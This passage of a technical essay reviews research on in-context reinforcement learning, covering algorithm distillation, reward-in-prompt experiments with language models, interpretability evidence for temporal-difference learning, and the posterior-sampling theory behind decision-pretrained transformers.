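The second half of this argument doesn't follow, because a repetition rule would also work after the reversal. Repeating an arm after a reward and switching otherwise doesn't depend on whether the arm's number is odd or even. A better test is whether such a rule would score close to UCB. Suppose one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other nine do so 10% of the time. The rule leaves the good arm after 10% of pulls. From a bad arm, it switches after 90% of pulls and lands on the good one a ninth of the time, so it moves to the good arm after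 10% of pulls. It therefore spends about half its pulls on the good arm and gets a reward on about 50% of all pulls. A method that keeps a running average for each arm eventually stays on the good one and gets a reward on nearly 90% of pulls.

If the arms gave rewards at random in this way, a model that came close to UCB was probably keeping some kind of tally over many pulls. The bandit task is therefore the best evidence for a learned algorithm in the 2022 experiments, but the algorithm is very simple, since UCB itself is little more than a tally.

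Most of the Key-to-Door test tasks were new to the model, which seems to make it a broader test, but each new task pairs two familiar squares. With about 2,000 training tasks and 81 squares, each square held the key in about 25 training tasks and the door in about 25 others. A small extension of Marks's rule covers the new tasks: walk to the square that gave the first reward, then to the square that gave the second, and wander whenever one of them is unknown.

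The same arithmetic suggests why models trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing in context. With only 18 tasks, most squares never hold the key or door, so training does little to push the model toward even the extended rule. The model needed many training tasks, but that does not show it learned anything more general than returning to two places.

### What more varied tasks add

Marks's proposed test requires a new kind of task rather than a new goal square. Moeini and colleagues surveyed results up to early 2025, and those closest to this test are mixed.

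The most favourable evidence that these models learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm comes from Kirsch and colleagues in 2023. They trained a model on tasks with a simulated four-legged body, and it then solved Cartpole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. They created additional training tasks by scrambling the observations and actions of existing ones with random projections. This makes it harder for a model to memorize what each number in its input means, and makes learning by trial more useful. They also found that the model's speed of improvement at test time depended on how fast the agents in its training records improved. A model imitating the course of learning would behave this way, but a fixed rule for returning to a reward would not obviously do so.

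Results on Procgen, a set of 16 computer games with generated levels, are less encouraging. Models have had difficulty learning games outside their training set, especially without an expert's demonstration. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the survey reports success on the 45 kinds of manipulation used in training, but not on the five held out for testing. It also reports that Bauer and colleagues' agents generalized across a large range of generated three-dimensional worlds, but those agents were trained on reward, so the result is weak evidence about imitators.

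Training on larger imitation datasets since then has not produced the kind of result Marks asked for either. In the grid world with hidden rules, algorithm distillation improved on new tasks but stayed far below the source agents' final level. Walking back to a rewarded square would help little there, so this improvement suggests that the model learned something broader than Marks's rule. The Vintix model succeeded on familiar robot tasks but failed on most new ones, which is roughly what task inference would produce.

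### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Large language models raise the same question in a different form, because their developers did not train them specifically on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew this contrast in a 2024 paper on whether language models can explore in context, objecting that earlier in-context learners were "explicitly trained to produce this behavior". Moeini and colleagues conceded that this might be true of models trained by imitation.

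Ordinary language models did badly in early tests on bandits. Song and colleagues summarize this work, including the study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by saying that the models often needed artificial help and still could not compete with standard bandit algorithms. To remedy this, Nie and colleagues distilled bandit algorithms into language models in a 2024 project called EVOLvE. As in algorithm distillation, the models were trained on the behavior of learning algorithms. The early failures were those of 2024 models and do not show what later ones can do.

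Song and colleagues then looked for reinforcement learning in language models on tasks other than bandits. They gave a model a task, scored its answer, and added the answer and its score, labelled "Reward", to the prompt. They repeated this many times, so the prompt filled up with earlier attempts. Each prompt also contained an instruction. In one version, the instruction alternated between asking for an answer unlike the previous ones and asking for the best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts. In another, the model chose which of these to do.

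Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. It also produced the rewards, by rating from 0 to 3 after each step how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. It solved 90% of the puzzles at least once with alternating instructions, and 84% when it chose for itself. Repeated independent attempts solved 49%, even with a program that checked the true answers to pick the best one. Self-Refine and Reflexion, which give the model written feedback instead of numbers, solved 47% and 44%.

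Similar improvements appeared in creative writing and in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, where the method beat the alternatives by about 20%. In competition mathematics, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 23% to 47% on one set of problems and from 9% to 33% on another. Song and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that the method wins in all settings. With Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, for example, Self-Refine solved 83% of the first set, compared with 80% for their method.

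Song and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Performance dropped when they set all the rewards to zero, and when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. Asking only for different answers, without any rewards, was also significantly worse. They needed this comparison because they scored each method by its best attempt so far, which rises with variety alone. A version that always asked the model to build on its best attempts did about as well as the full method, so the instruction to explore may not have helped much.

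In their most interesting test, the model had to write abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and its reward was the overlap with the real abstract. The model could learn what the abstract contained only from this reward. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent attempts and Reflexion soon levelled off. The reward measures how much of the real text appears in the model's version, so unless the length was fixed, some of the improvement could have come from writing longer abstracts.

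### Keeping the attempts and changing the scores

If rewards drive the improvement, false rewards should stop it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward was the share of automatic tests that a program passed. They compared prompts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards, which label the worst attempt as the best and the best as the worst. They also tested prompts with no earlier attempts. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from each set, with 50 attempts per programming problem and 10 per ScienceWorld task.

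Showing the model its earlier attempts clearly helped on all three sets, but the rewards attached to them hardly mattered. Random and missing rewards gave almost the same improvement as true ones, and even with flipped rewards the model scored well above the condition without earlier attempts. Final scores with true rewards did not differ significantly from those with random or missing rewards, though this does not rule out a benefit. On HumanEval+, the estimated advantage of true rewards over none was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.056 to 0.130.

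In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same five earlier attempts in every condition and changed only the rewards. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than without earlier attempts. In 133, it improved, but did at least as well with random or flipped rewards as with true ones. The model improved and did best with true rewards in only 14, or 3.9%.

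That last figure probably understates how useful rewards are. The 14 cases are fewer than one in ten of the 147 with any improvement, but if rewards had no effect and scores differed only by chance, true rewards would come out best of the three about a third of the time. The much lower share suggests that many scores were tied, perhaps because the model solved the problem whatever the label, and Kwon and colleagues count ties as evidence that rewards don't matter. In the experiment where attempts accumulated, about half of the improvement on MBPP+ depended on the rewards.

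Their most direct measurement was of copying. They put ten earlier programs in the prompt, had Qwen-3.5-9B write 500 new ones, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten. Without the earlier programs in the prompt, 16.3% matched by coincidence. The share was 34.3% with the programs but no rewards, and 30.5% with the programs and their true rewards. Labelling all ten as failures lowered it only to about 27%, and an instruction not to repeat them left it at about 30%.

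Rewards pushed the model in the right direction. The best program reappeared in 1.8% of the answers without rewards, in 3.0% with true ones, and in 1.6% when its label was flipped. These differences are large in relative terms but much smaller than the effect of position. Moving the best program to the end of the prompt raised its share to 13.2% (a fuller table in the same paper gives 14.9%). Kwon and colleagues estimate that changing a reward alters a program's probability by at most 14% as much as showing the program does.

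They also damaged the earlier attempts. When they mixed the lines of two programs together, so that most of the results would not run, the average score on MBPP+ was 0.251, compared with 0.245 for the intact history. Attempts at a different problem gave only 0.122. Kwon and colleagues conclude that earlier attempts help if they are real attempts at the same task, even when they are incorrect. The ScienceWorld results are weaker evidence for this. The intact history scored −42.2 and attempts at a different task scored −43.0, so the history was hardly more useful than irrelevant material, and scrambling it could not lower the score much.

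The disagreement between the two studies may come partly from their setups. Song and colleagues used larger models for most of their tests, gave a separate reward for each step in the Game of 24, and explicitly told the model to use the highest-scoring attempts. Kwon and colleagues did most of their detailed measurements on one 9-billion-parameter model and tested no model with more than 100 billion. They also found that flipping the rewards did more harm when they wrote them in words, from "failure" to "success", so the model may have had trouble reading the numbers.

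The experiments suggest that language models, at least at this size, copy their earlier attempts strongly and use the rewards weakly. In this respect they are more like the expert-distilled model than Marks's rule, which copies only after a reward. Kwon and colleagues exclude models trained for in-context reinforcement learning from their conclusion, so it does not apply to algorithm distillation.

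### Looking inside the network

A network can behave like a learning algorithm without computing anything like one, so some researchers have examined the computation directly. Much of this work concerns *temporal-difference learning*, a standard way to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The agent compares its estimate for the current situation with the sum of the reward it receives next and its discounted estimate for the next situation. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*, and the agent adjusts its estimate for the current situation to reduce it.

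Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a transformer can carry out this procedure in a single pass. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates their construction. Each remembered step occupies one column of the input, which holds a description φ_i of the situation, the discounted description of the next one, and the reward R_{i+1}. With suitable weights, each layer of the network performs the update

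w_{l+1} = w_l + Σ_i (R_{i+1} + γ w_l·φ_{i+1} − w_l·φ_i) φ_i,

where w_l contains the estimates after l layers and the expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error at step i. The network never stores w_l in its weights. Each layer changes only the place in the column that originally held the reward, and that place then holds the current error.

For example, suppose situation A leads to situation B without a reward, B leads to the exit with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. All estimates start at 0. The first layer computes an error of 1 at B and raises B's estimate to 1. The second layer multiplies B's estimate by γ, which gives an error of 0.9 at A, and raises A's estimate to 0.9. After that, both errors are 0. Each layer carries the reward one step further back, so a network that works this way needs more layers when rewards arrive later.

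This proves that the right weights exist, and Wang and colleagues also found that training can produce them. But the network only estimates the value of a fixed way of acting and does not choose actions. It was also trained with a reward-based method rather than log loss, and the theory covers only a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input.

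A model trained to predict text is closer to an imitator. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a small game in which a first choice leads to one of two places without any reward, and a second choice there yields a reward. The model played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs, with random choices in the first seven episodes. The 70B model did clearly better than chance, but a version with 8 billion parameters did not.

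Demircan and colleagues then compared simple learners by their total log loss in predicting the model's choices, where lower is better. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action, scored 2,729. A version that considers only immediate rewards scored 2,864. A rule that repeats frequent choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing. That last score is weaker evidence against repetition than it looks, because a repetition rule with adjustable strength could never do worse than guessing, and theirs ignored rewards. A rule that repeats the sequence of choices that has earned the most reward would be a stronger competitor, since the rewards in this game were fixed.

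Demircan and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break Llama's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature rose and fell with the temporal-difference error of the Q-learning model, with a correlation of 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variation. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama played significantly worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make its choices look less like Q-learning.

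Their second task is almost the same as the prediction problem in algorithm distillation. They recorded 50 Q-learning agents as they learned to cross a 5-by-5 grid, and had Llama predict each agent's next move from the record so far. Its predictions improved as the record grew. They were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones and left the moves unchanged, so Llama was using the rewards, not only the moves. Switching off four features that tracked the temporal-difference error reduced its accuracy, while switching off four unrelated features made very little difference.

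These experiments show that a model trained on ordinary text can compute something resembling the error signal of a learning algorithm, and that the model's predictions depend on this signal. They do not show how the network produces the signal, or that it runs the whole algorithm. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task and acknowledge that the features they found may not carry over to other tasks.

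Evidence from attention alone is harder to interpret. Song and colleagues found that 597 of 2,048 attention units in Qwen3-32B (29%) attended significantly more or less to earlier answers depending on their reward, when chance would produce about 5%. But later answers tend to have higher rewards, so some of these units may be responding to position. Laskin and colleagues' attention maps show their model drawing on several past episodes, but Marks's rule would also require this, because it has to find the rewarded episode.

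### Tests that separate the explanations

Swapping the rewards, as Kwon and colleagues did, distinguishes copying from any process that depends on reward, but it cannot distinguish Marks's rule from a general algorithm, because false rewards would disrupt both. Telling those two apart requires tasks in which returning to an earlier success is a mistake or is not enough.

| Test | Repetition of successes | Task inference | General learning algorithm |
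|---|---|---|---|
| A bad action pays once by luck | returns to the bad action | copes if training included similar luck | discounts it as evidence builds up |
| The best route appears only in pieces, in different episodes | repeats the best single episode | finds the route if the task is familiar | joins the pieces |
| The goal moves during the run | goes back to the old place | copes if training included such moves | abandons the old place and searches again |
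| The task is of a new kind | helps only after a lucky success | acts as if in the nearest familiar task | improves with experience |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model may be a mixture. A model may also do badly on one of the tests because the algorithm it learned is imperfect. The source algorithms, for example, recover slowly when the goal moves.

Another test would be to train one model on the histories of UCB and another on those of an algorithm that explores purely at random, using the same tasks for both. If the models imitate their sources, each should reproduce its source's pattern of exploration, including its wasteful pulls. If both have instead learned to repeat whatever was rewarded, they should behave much the same after the first success.

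Another check uses the training loss and requires no new environment. An experimenter could write Marks's rule as a program that assigns a probability to every action, fit its few parameters to the training histories, and compute its log loss on histories from new tasks. If the distilled model predicts those histories no better than the program does, this check gives no evidence that the model learned more than the rule.

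## What the imitator converges to when its teacher knows more

The source algorithms in algorithm distillation choose actions based on their own records, so an imitator with the same record can in principle reproduce their choices exactly. Some teachers have more information. A person who has seen a maze from above can point to the right turn, and a program that generated a bandit problem can identify its best arm. A student can't copy such a teacher exactly, because the teacher's choices depend on information missing from the student's input. Log loss still has a unique minimum, and the policy at that minimum is posterior sampling, a well-known learning algorithm.

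### Training on the right answer

In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which learns from a teacher of this kind and which Vintix II later used. To build a training example, they draw a task at random and generate a record of interactions with it, which lists situations, actions, rewards and the situations that followed. They then pick a *query*, a situation in which the model must act, and look up the best action for it, which they can do because they made the task. They train the model with log loss to give the best action a high probability, given the record and the query.

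The actions in the record do not count towards the loss, so an expert, a learning algorithm or a random number generator can produce them. The model imitates only the teacher that supplies the labels. At test time, the model faces a new task without a teacher. It can either start from an empty record, sampling each action from its own probabilities and adding the result to the record, or act on a finished record it is given.

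The sum over possible tasks that gave the best prediction in algorithm distillation applies here too. If D is the record, s the query and M a task,

P(a | D, s) = Σ_M P(M | D) · π*_M(a | s),

where π*_M(a | s) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in situation s of task M. DPT's teacher, unlike a source algorithm, ignores the record and responds only to the task. The record therefore matters only through P(M | D), the probability of each task given the record, or *posterior*. The best prediction is the teacher's action averaged over the tasks that are still possible, with more weight on the more probable ones.

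*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, gives the same probabilities. It draws one task at random from the posterior and takes the action that would be best in that task. Its probability of taking action a is the sum, over tasks, of the probability of drawing the task times the probability that a is the best action there, which is the formula above. A model that samples from its best prediction therefore behaves like a Thompson sampler, even though it never draws a task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) had already derived Thompson sampling by sampling from the averaged actions of an expert who knows the task.

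### Two arms, one of them good

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each arm is the good one in half of the tasks. The teacher always names the good arm.

With an empty record, the label is the left arm half the time, so the best prediction is 50% for each arm. The expected reward on the first pull is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Now suppose the model pulls the left arm and gets nothing. A loss has probability 0.1 if the left arm is good and 0.9 if it is bad, so by Bayes' rule the left arm is good with probability

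(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

In the training data, the label after such a record is the left arm 10% of the time, so the model pulls the left arm again with probability 0.1. After a win, that probability would be 0.9.

The first pull points to the truth with probability 0.9, whichever arm it was. The second pull therefore lands on the good arm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected reward is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. The same calculation gives the next two pulls:

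| Pull | Chance of pulling the good arm | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.756 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.812 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.860 |

An agent that knew the good arm would earn 0.9 per pull, or 3.6 in total. The model earns about 2.93, and the difference of 0.67 is its *regret*, the reward lost compared with that agent. As in algorithm distillation, rewards appear in the record but not in the loss. They help the model predict the label, which here is the good arm.

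A reward maximizer would do better on the second pull by staying after a win and switching after a loss, which puts it on the good arm 90% of the time and earns 0.82 on average. The model doesn't always do this because log loss trains it to match its action probabilities to its uncertainty about which arm is better. Always taking the model's most probable action would fix this, but would fail in other tasks. Suppose the first arm gives a reward half the time in every task, while the second gives one 90% of the time in two tasks out of five and 10% of the time in the rest. Before any pulls, the first arm is the better one with probability 0.6. A model that always takes the most probable action pulls that arm forever, since those pulls reveal nothing about the second arm. A model that samples starts by pulling the second arm 40% of the time, and its record soon shows whether that arm is good.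 Lee and colleagues therefore sample when the model collects its own record, and take the most probable action when the record is fixed.

Imitating a perfect teacher can still produce a poor explorer. Suppose a prize is behind one of 100 doors, the agent can open one door per episode, and a sign around the corner gives the number of the right door. The teacher knows the number, so it never reads the sign. Its probability of reading the sign is 0 in every task, so the average over tasks is also 0, and the ideal imitator never reads the sign either. Instead, it opens doors it has not yet ruled out, and needs about 50 episodes on average to find the prize. Thompson sampling has the same weakness, because it only takes actions that would be best if it knew which task it was in.

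### The theorem and its conditions

For bandits, the argument above is almost the whole proof. Tasks with many steps need an extra idea. *Posterior sampling*, the usual extension of Thompson sampling to these tasks, draws one task at the start of an episode and follows its best policy to the end. A model given only the record and the current situation in effect draws a new task at every step. If the goal is equally likely to be far to the left or far to the right, the model may step left, then right, then left again.

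Lee and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by also giving the model the situations and actions of the current episode. During pretraining, they choose these situations independently of the task and label them with the teacher's actions. The best prediction for the h-th action is then W_h / W_{h−1}, where

W_h = Σ_M P(M | D) · π*_M(a_1 | s_1) · … · π*_M(a_h | s_h), and W_0 = 1.

The model uses the actions it has already taken to infer which task it is acting on. Once it has stepped left, tasks with a goal on the left gain weight, so it keeps going left. Multiplying its predicted action probabilities over an episode of H steps cancels every W except W_H, which is the probability of taking all of those actions when acting on a single task drawn from the posterior. A posterior sampler takes them with the same probability.

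Their Theorem 1 states that, for any task and any record, the model and a posterior sampler generate every possible sequence of situations and actions with the same probability. The sampler's starting beliefs are the frequencies of tasks in pretraining. The theorem assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution perfectly, so that its probabilities equal the true ones for every query, record and partial episode. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by showing that, for transformers of limited complexity, the lowest-loss model approaches the true probabilities as the number of training examples grows. Their argument still assumes that training finds the lowest loss and that the training data cover every input that matters.

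The theorem also requires records that are *compliant*, which means that whoever collected them chose each action from the record so far and the current situation, without private knowledge of the task. To see why, write out the posterior for a record of steps i:

P(M | D) ∝ P(M) · Π_i P(a_i | s_i, D_{i−1}, M) · P(r_i, s'_i | s_i, a_i, M)

Here r_i is the reward, s'_i the next situation and D_{i−1} the record before step i. If the collector chose actions from the record alone, the factor for a_i is the same in every task and cancels. The posterior then depends only on how the task responded to the actions. Any two such collectors that can produce the same records therefore lead to the same ideal model, which Lee and colleagues prove as a separate result.

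If the collector had private knowledge, each recorded action is a clue to that knowledge. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows the contents always opens the box with the prize, so a model trained on the expert's records learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model picks a box at random, it still predicts the prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own uninformed action as evidence about the world.

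The same thing can happen with the two arms. Suppose the records came from a collector who pulled the good arm 80% of the time. After one pull of the left arm and a loss, the left arm is good with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, because the collector's choice of that arm is evidence that it is good. At test time the model makes its own first pull at random, so the right figure is still 10%. Because the model uses the 31% figure, it returns to losing arms too often, and its expected reward on the second pull falls from 0.756 to 0.713.

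When the conditions hold, known results about posterior sampling carry over to the model. For tasks with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, Lee and colleagues bound the total regret over K episodes, averaged over test tasks, by a quantity proportional to C·H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows with the square root of K, so the bound on regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. C is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than in pretraining. If testing includes a task that pretraining left out, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

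### The reduced expert

Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, put algorithm distillation and DPT into one framework. A *context algorithm* interacts with the tasks and produces the records, and an *expert* supplies the action that the model must predict at each step. The expert may see the whole record, including later steps, and the task. Log loss trains the model towards the *reduced expert*, which is the expert's action probabilities, averaged over everything the model cannot see, given the record so far.

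| Method | What the expert's action depends on | Reduced expert |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | the record so far | the source algorithm itself |
| DPT | the task and the current situation | Thompson sampling |
| Approximate DPT | the whole record, including later steps | near Thompson sampling if the expert's estimates are good |

The approximate version is for cases where nobody knows the best action, so the expert has to estimate it from the completed record.

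Lin and colleagues' Theorem 6 bounds how far the trained model's reward can be from that of the reduced expert. With n training records of T steps each, and rewards between −1 and 1, the difference in expected total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

c · T² · √𝓡 · ( √(ln(N·T/δ) / n) + √ε ).

Here c is a constant, N measures how many appreciably different algorithms the network can represent, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the reduced expert. The bound applies in both directions, so the model cannot do much worse or much better than the reduced expert.

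The factor 𝓡, the *distribution ratio*, appears because the model trains on the context algorithm's records but has to act on its own. Low log loss makes the model close to the reduced expert on records like those in training. Lin and colleagues then transfer this closeness to the records that the reduced expert would produce, which costs a factor of √𝓡. Finally, they add up the small differences over T steps, each of which could affect up to T rewards, and so get T². The ratio itself is the average, over the reduced expert's own runs, of the product

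Π_t [probability of action a_t under the reduced expert] / [probability of a_t under the context algorithm].

In algorithm distillation, the source algorithm is both the expert and the context algorithm, so 𝓡 is 1. With enough data, the model's reward gets close to the source's, whether the source is good or bad. If the source always pulls the two arms at random, the ideal imitator does too, and it earns 0.5 per pull on average however many records it trains on.

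In DPT, the same random records lead to a Thompson sampler, which earns 0.756 on its second pull. The records need only be compliant and varied enough. Their quality changes 𝓡, and so how many of them training requires. Once a Thompson sampler has settled on the good arm, a random collector matches each of its pulls only half the time, so 𝓡 roughly doubles with every further pull and becomes enormous over 200 pulls. Adding records from the reduced expert, here a Thompson sampler, solves this problem, because 𝓡 is at most 2 if half the records come from it.

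Lin and colleagues tested this on bandits with five arms and 200 pulls. They trained DPT models on records from a mixture of random play and Thompson sampling, with Thompson sampling making up 0, 10, 50 or 100% of the mixture. Regret was higher when the ratio was larger. Even with purely random records, the model imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 pulls, better than the theorem predicts.

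The theorem is more useful for identifying what the model converges to than for estimating how much data it needs. Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent LinUCB, a version of UCB for bandits whose rewards depend linearly on known features of each arm. With the hidden constants set to 1 and a network the size of the one in their proof, the bound would start to rule anything out in the setting of their experiment only with more than 10^17 records. Yet 100,000 records were enough in that experiment to bring a much smaller network close to LinUCB.

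A tighter guarantee exists when the student can see everything the teacher responds to. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses log-loss imitation of an arbitrary expert, which need not perform well. The main assumption is *realizability*, meaning that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the learner uses one policy for all steps, the gap in total reward between them is at most a constant times R·ln|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 1.4% of R, up to the constant.

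Unlike the standard older analysis, this bound is not multiplied by the number of steps. The older analysis has that factor because it counts the learner's mistakes per step and allows each one to ruin the rest of the run. Log loss summed over a run is minus the log of the probability of the whole sequence of actions, so a low total limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's gap to the expert also did not grow with the length of the run. Experts that choose randomly are harder to imitate, and when rewards add up over the steps, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length.

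These results apply naturally to algorithm distillation if the "situation" is the record so far and the expert is the source algorithm. They do not apply directly to DPT, because its teacher sees the task and no policy that sees only the record can match it, so realizability fails for the teacher and can hold only for the reduced expert.

### Bandits and dark rooms

Lee and colleagues first tested DPT on five-armed bandits, with average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The records contained up to 500 pulls by collectors with arbitrary preferences. Given a fixed record, DPT chose better arms than a rule that takes the highest average so far, and did about as well as Thompson sampling. When it collected its own record, its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling, even with noisier rewards than in training. It could also beat the algorithm that collected its records when the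 rewards had a linear structure that the algorithm ignored.

A model trained on records biased towards the best arm behaved differently, as the compliance condition would suggest. It resembled a cautious rule that avoids arms with little evidence, and it did well when test records had the same bias. The private knowledge reflected in the records misleads a model that chooses its own actions, but it helps when someone equally well informed collected the test record.

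Lin and colleagues also compared the two methods on bandits. Their model trained on LinUCB's records had lower regret than Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB. On five-armed bandits where every reward is 0 or 1, DPT matched Thompson sampling, which did worse than UCB. In another run on such bandits, the regret curve of a model that imitated UCB overlapped with UCB's. Training on labels that always name the best arm therefore produced a worse algorithm here than imitating UCB would have. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues' models did poorly on shifted rewards and longer runs, while Lee and colleagues reported good results on changed rewards.

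In a 10×10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained models on 80 goals and tested them on the other 20. DPT reached an average return of 61.5 when given records of random wandering, which themselves averaged 1.1. When the record included a step onto the goal, DPT walked straight there. Algorithm distillation did well with expert records but worse with random ones. It has learned to continue a learning curve, so it tends to follow a random record with slightly less random behavior. With no prior records, DPT solved the new tasks faster than algorithm distillation and ended with a higher return than RL².

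Marks's explanation for algorithm distillation also fits these results, because a single reward still reveals the goal. In this room, a posterior sampler is little more than his rule with a better search, since it heads only for squares it has not ruled out.

The theorem does not explain DPT's results on the 20 held-out goals. An exact posterior sampler whose prior covered only the 80 training goals would give those 20 squares zero probability and never set out for them, so C in the regret bound is infinite. DPT succeeds on these goals because its network generalizes in a way that the exact sampler would not.

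Pretraining DPT requires knowing the best action, a requirement that is hard to meet outside toy problems. Lee and colleagues relaxed it by training an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on each of the 80 tasks, then using its final policy as the teacher and its training data as the records. This version did about as well as the original and better than algorithm distillation. Both methods can use the same training runs, so the advantage comes from the choice of label, which is the agent's next action in algorithm distillation and the action its final policy would take in DPT.

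### Do trained models sample from the posterior?

Low regret is weak evidence that a model samples from a posterior, because many algorithms have low regret. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested the claim more directly by checking for two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

In a standard bandit with known noise, the posterior depends only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the pulls in each record by reward, or replaced each arm's rewards with different numbers that had the same average. Neither change would affect a posterior sampler's probabilities.

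The other property is that a posterior sampler's probabilities form a *martingale*. When the sampler simulates more pulls from its own beliefs, its probability for an arm may rise or fall in any one simulation, but on average it must stay the same. Otherwise the sampler could predict which way its beliefs would move, and should have moved them already. DPT predicts only actions and cannot simulate rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict both. DPT′ predicts the best arm and the reward from it. GDPT trains on the records of a Thompson sampler and predicts the sampler's next pull and the reward that follows, so it is closer to algorithm distillation.

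Every model failed every test of the first property, on three kinds of bandit and at all record lengths. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. Many of the p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, were below 10^−100. To check whether sensitivity to order was the cause, Chen and colleagues built versions of DPT and DPT′ that ignore the order of the record. These passed the sorting test by design but still failed the others.

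The p-values show that the deviations are real but don't measure their size. With 5,000 records per test, an average shift of 0.2 percentage points would be significant even if shifts in individual records typically varied by five points. Chen and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling, and it stayed above zero even where the two performed about equally well.

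The altered records are also unlike the training data. A record of 50 or more pulls in perfect order of reward would almost never occur in pretraining, and the replacement rewards spread almost twice as widely as the training noise. Training with log loss puts little or no constraint on the models' predictions for such inputs. Failing these tests shows that the models do not apply the posterior formula to every possible record, as Theorem 1 assumes they do, but they could still be close to it on ordinary records.

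The martingale test of DPT′ has a different problem, because even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail it. The model simulates an arm's reward as if that arm were the best one, so the simulated rewards are too high. In the earlier example with one familiar and one uncertain arm, the uncertain arm starts with a 40% chance of being the better one, but after one simulated pull by an ideal DPT′, that probability would average 55%. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and it comes from the way the test generates rewards.

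This objection does not apply to GDPT, which predicts the reward that actually followed each pull, so its failures are better evidence. But the networks were small, with four layers and 80,000 training tasks for two of the three kinds of bandit, and a larger model might come closer to the ideal. GDPT's regret on bandits with normally distributed rewards was close to Thompson sampling's even though it failed the tests, so the matching regret curves in the earlier experiments do not show that DPT samples from a posterior.

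## How an imitator can outperform the process it was trained on

When a model imitates a source algorithm from complete records, Lin, Bai and Mei's bound limits the difference in reward in both directions, so with enough data the model should do about as well as its source and no better. Yet algorithm distillation learned new tasks in fewer steps than its source did, and DPT beat the algorithm that collected some of its records. In most such cases, log loss still only trains the model to match a distribution, and the advantage comes from how researchers selected or arranged the data, or from what the model learned across many tasks. A few recent methods also add an objective that depends on reward. It matters what the model beat, because learning faster than the source is a smaller achievement than finishing above the best behaviour in the data.

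### Histories with episodes left out

In the single-actor experiment by Laskin and colleagues, the model that outpaced its source was trained on every tenth episode, or 200 of the 2,000 episodes from each task.

Suppose the source's share of good moves rises evenly from 20% to 100% over the 2,000 episodes, or 0.04 percentage points per episode. The thinned history has the same rise in 200 episodes, or 0.4 points per episode. A model that matches the thinned history exactly therefore reaches 100% in 200 episodes, ten times as fast as the source.

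Thinning also makes the improvement easier to learn. If the model's input holds four episodes, their average share is 0.1 percentage points below the next episode's in the full history and 1 point below it in the thinned one. A model that copies this average instead of predicting the improvement has extra loss that grows with the square of the gap. When the share is near 60%, thinning raises the extra loss from about 0.000002 to about 0.0002 per action.

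However, the source needed the nine missing episodes. It may have found the key in one of them, so in the next recorded episode it heads for a square that the thinned record gives no reason to visit. The model can only average over the tasks that are still possible given that record, so it learns to act like an agent with more experience than the record contains. Thinning therefore brings algorithm distillation closer to DPT, whose teacher already knows the task.

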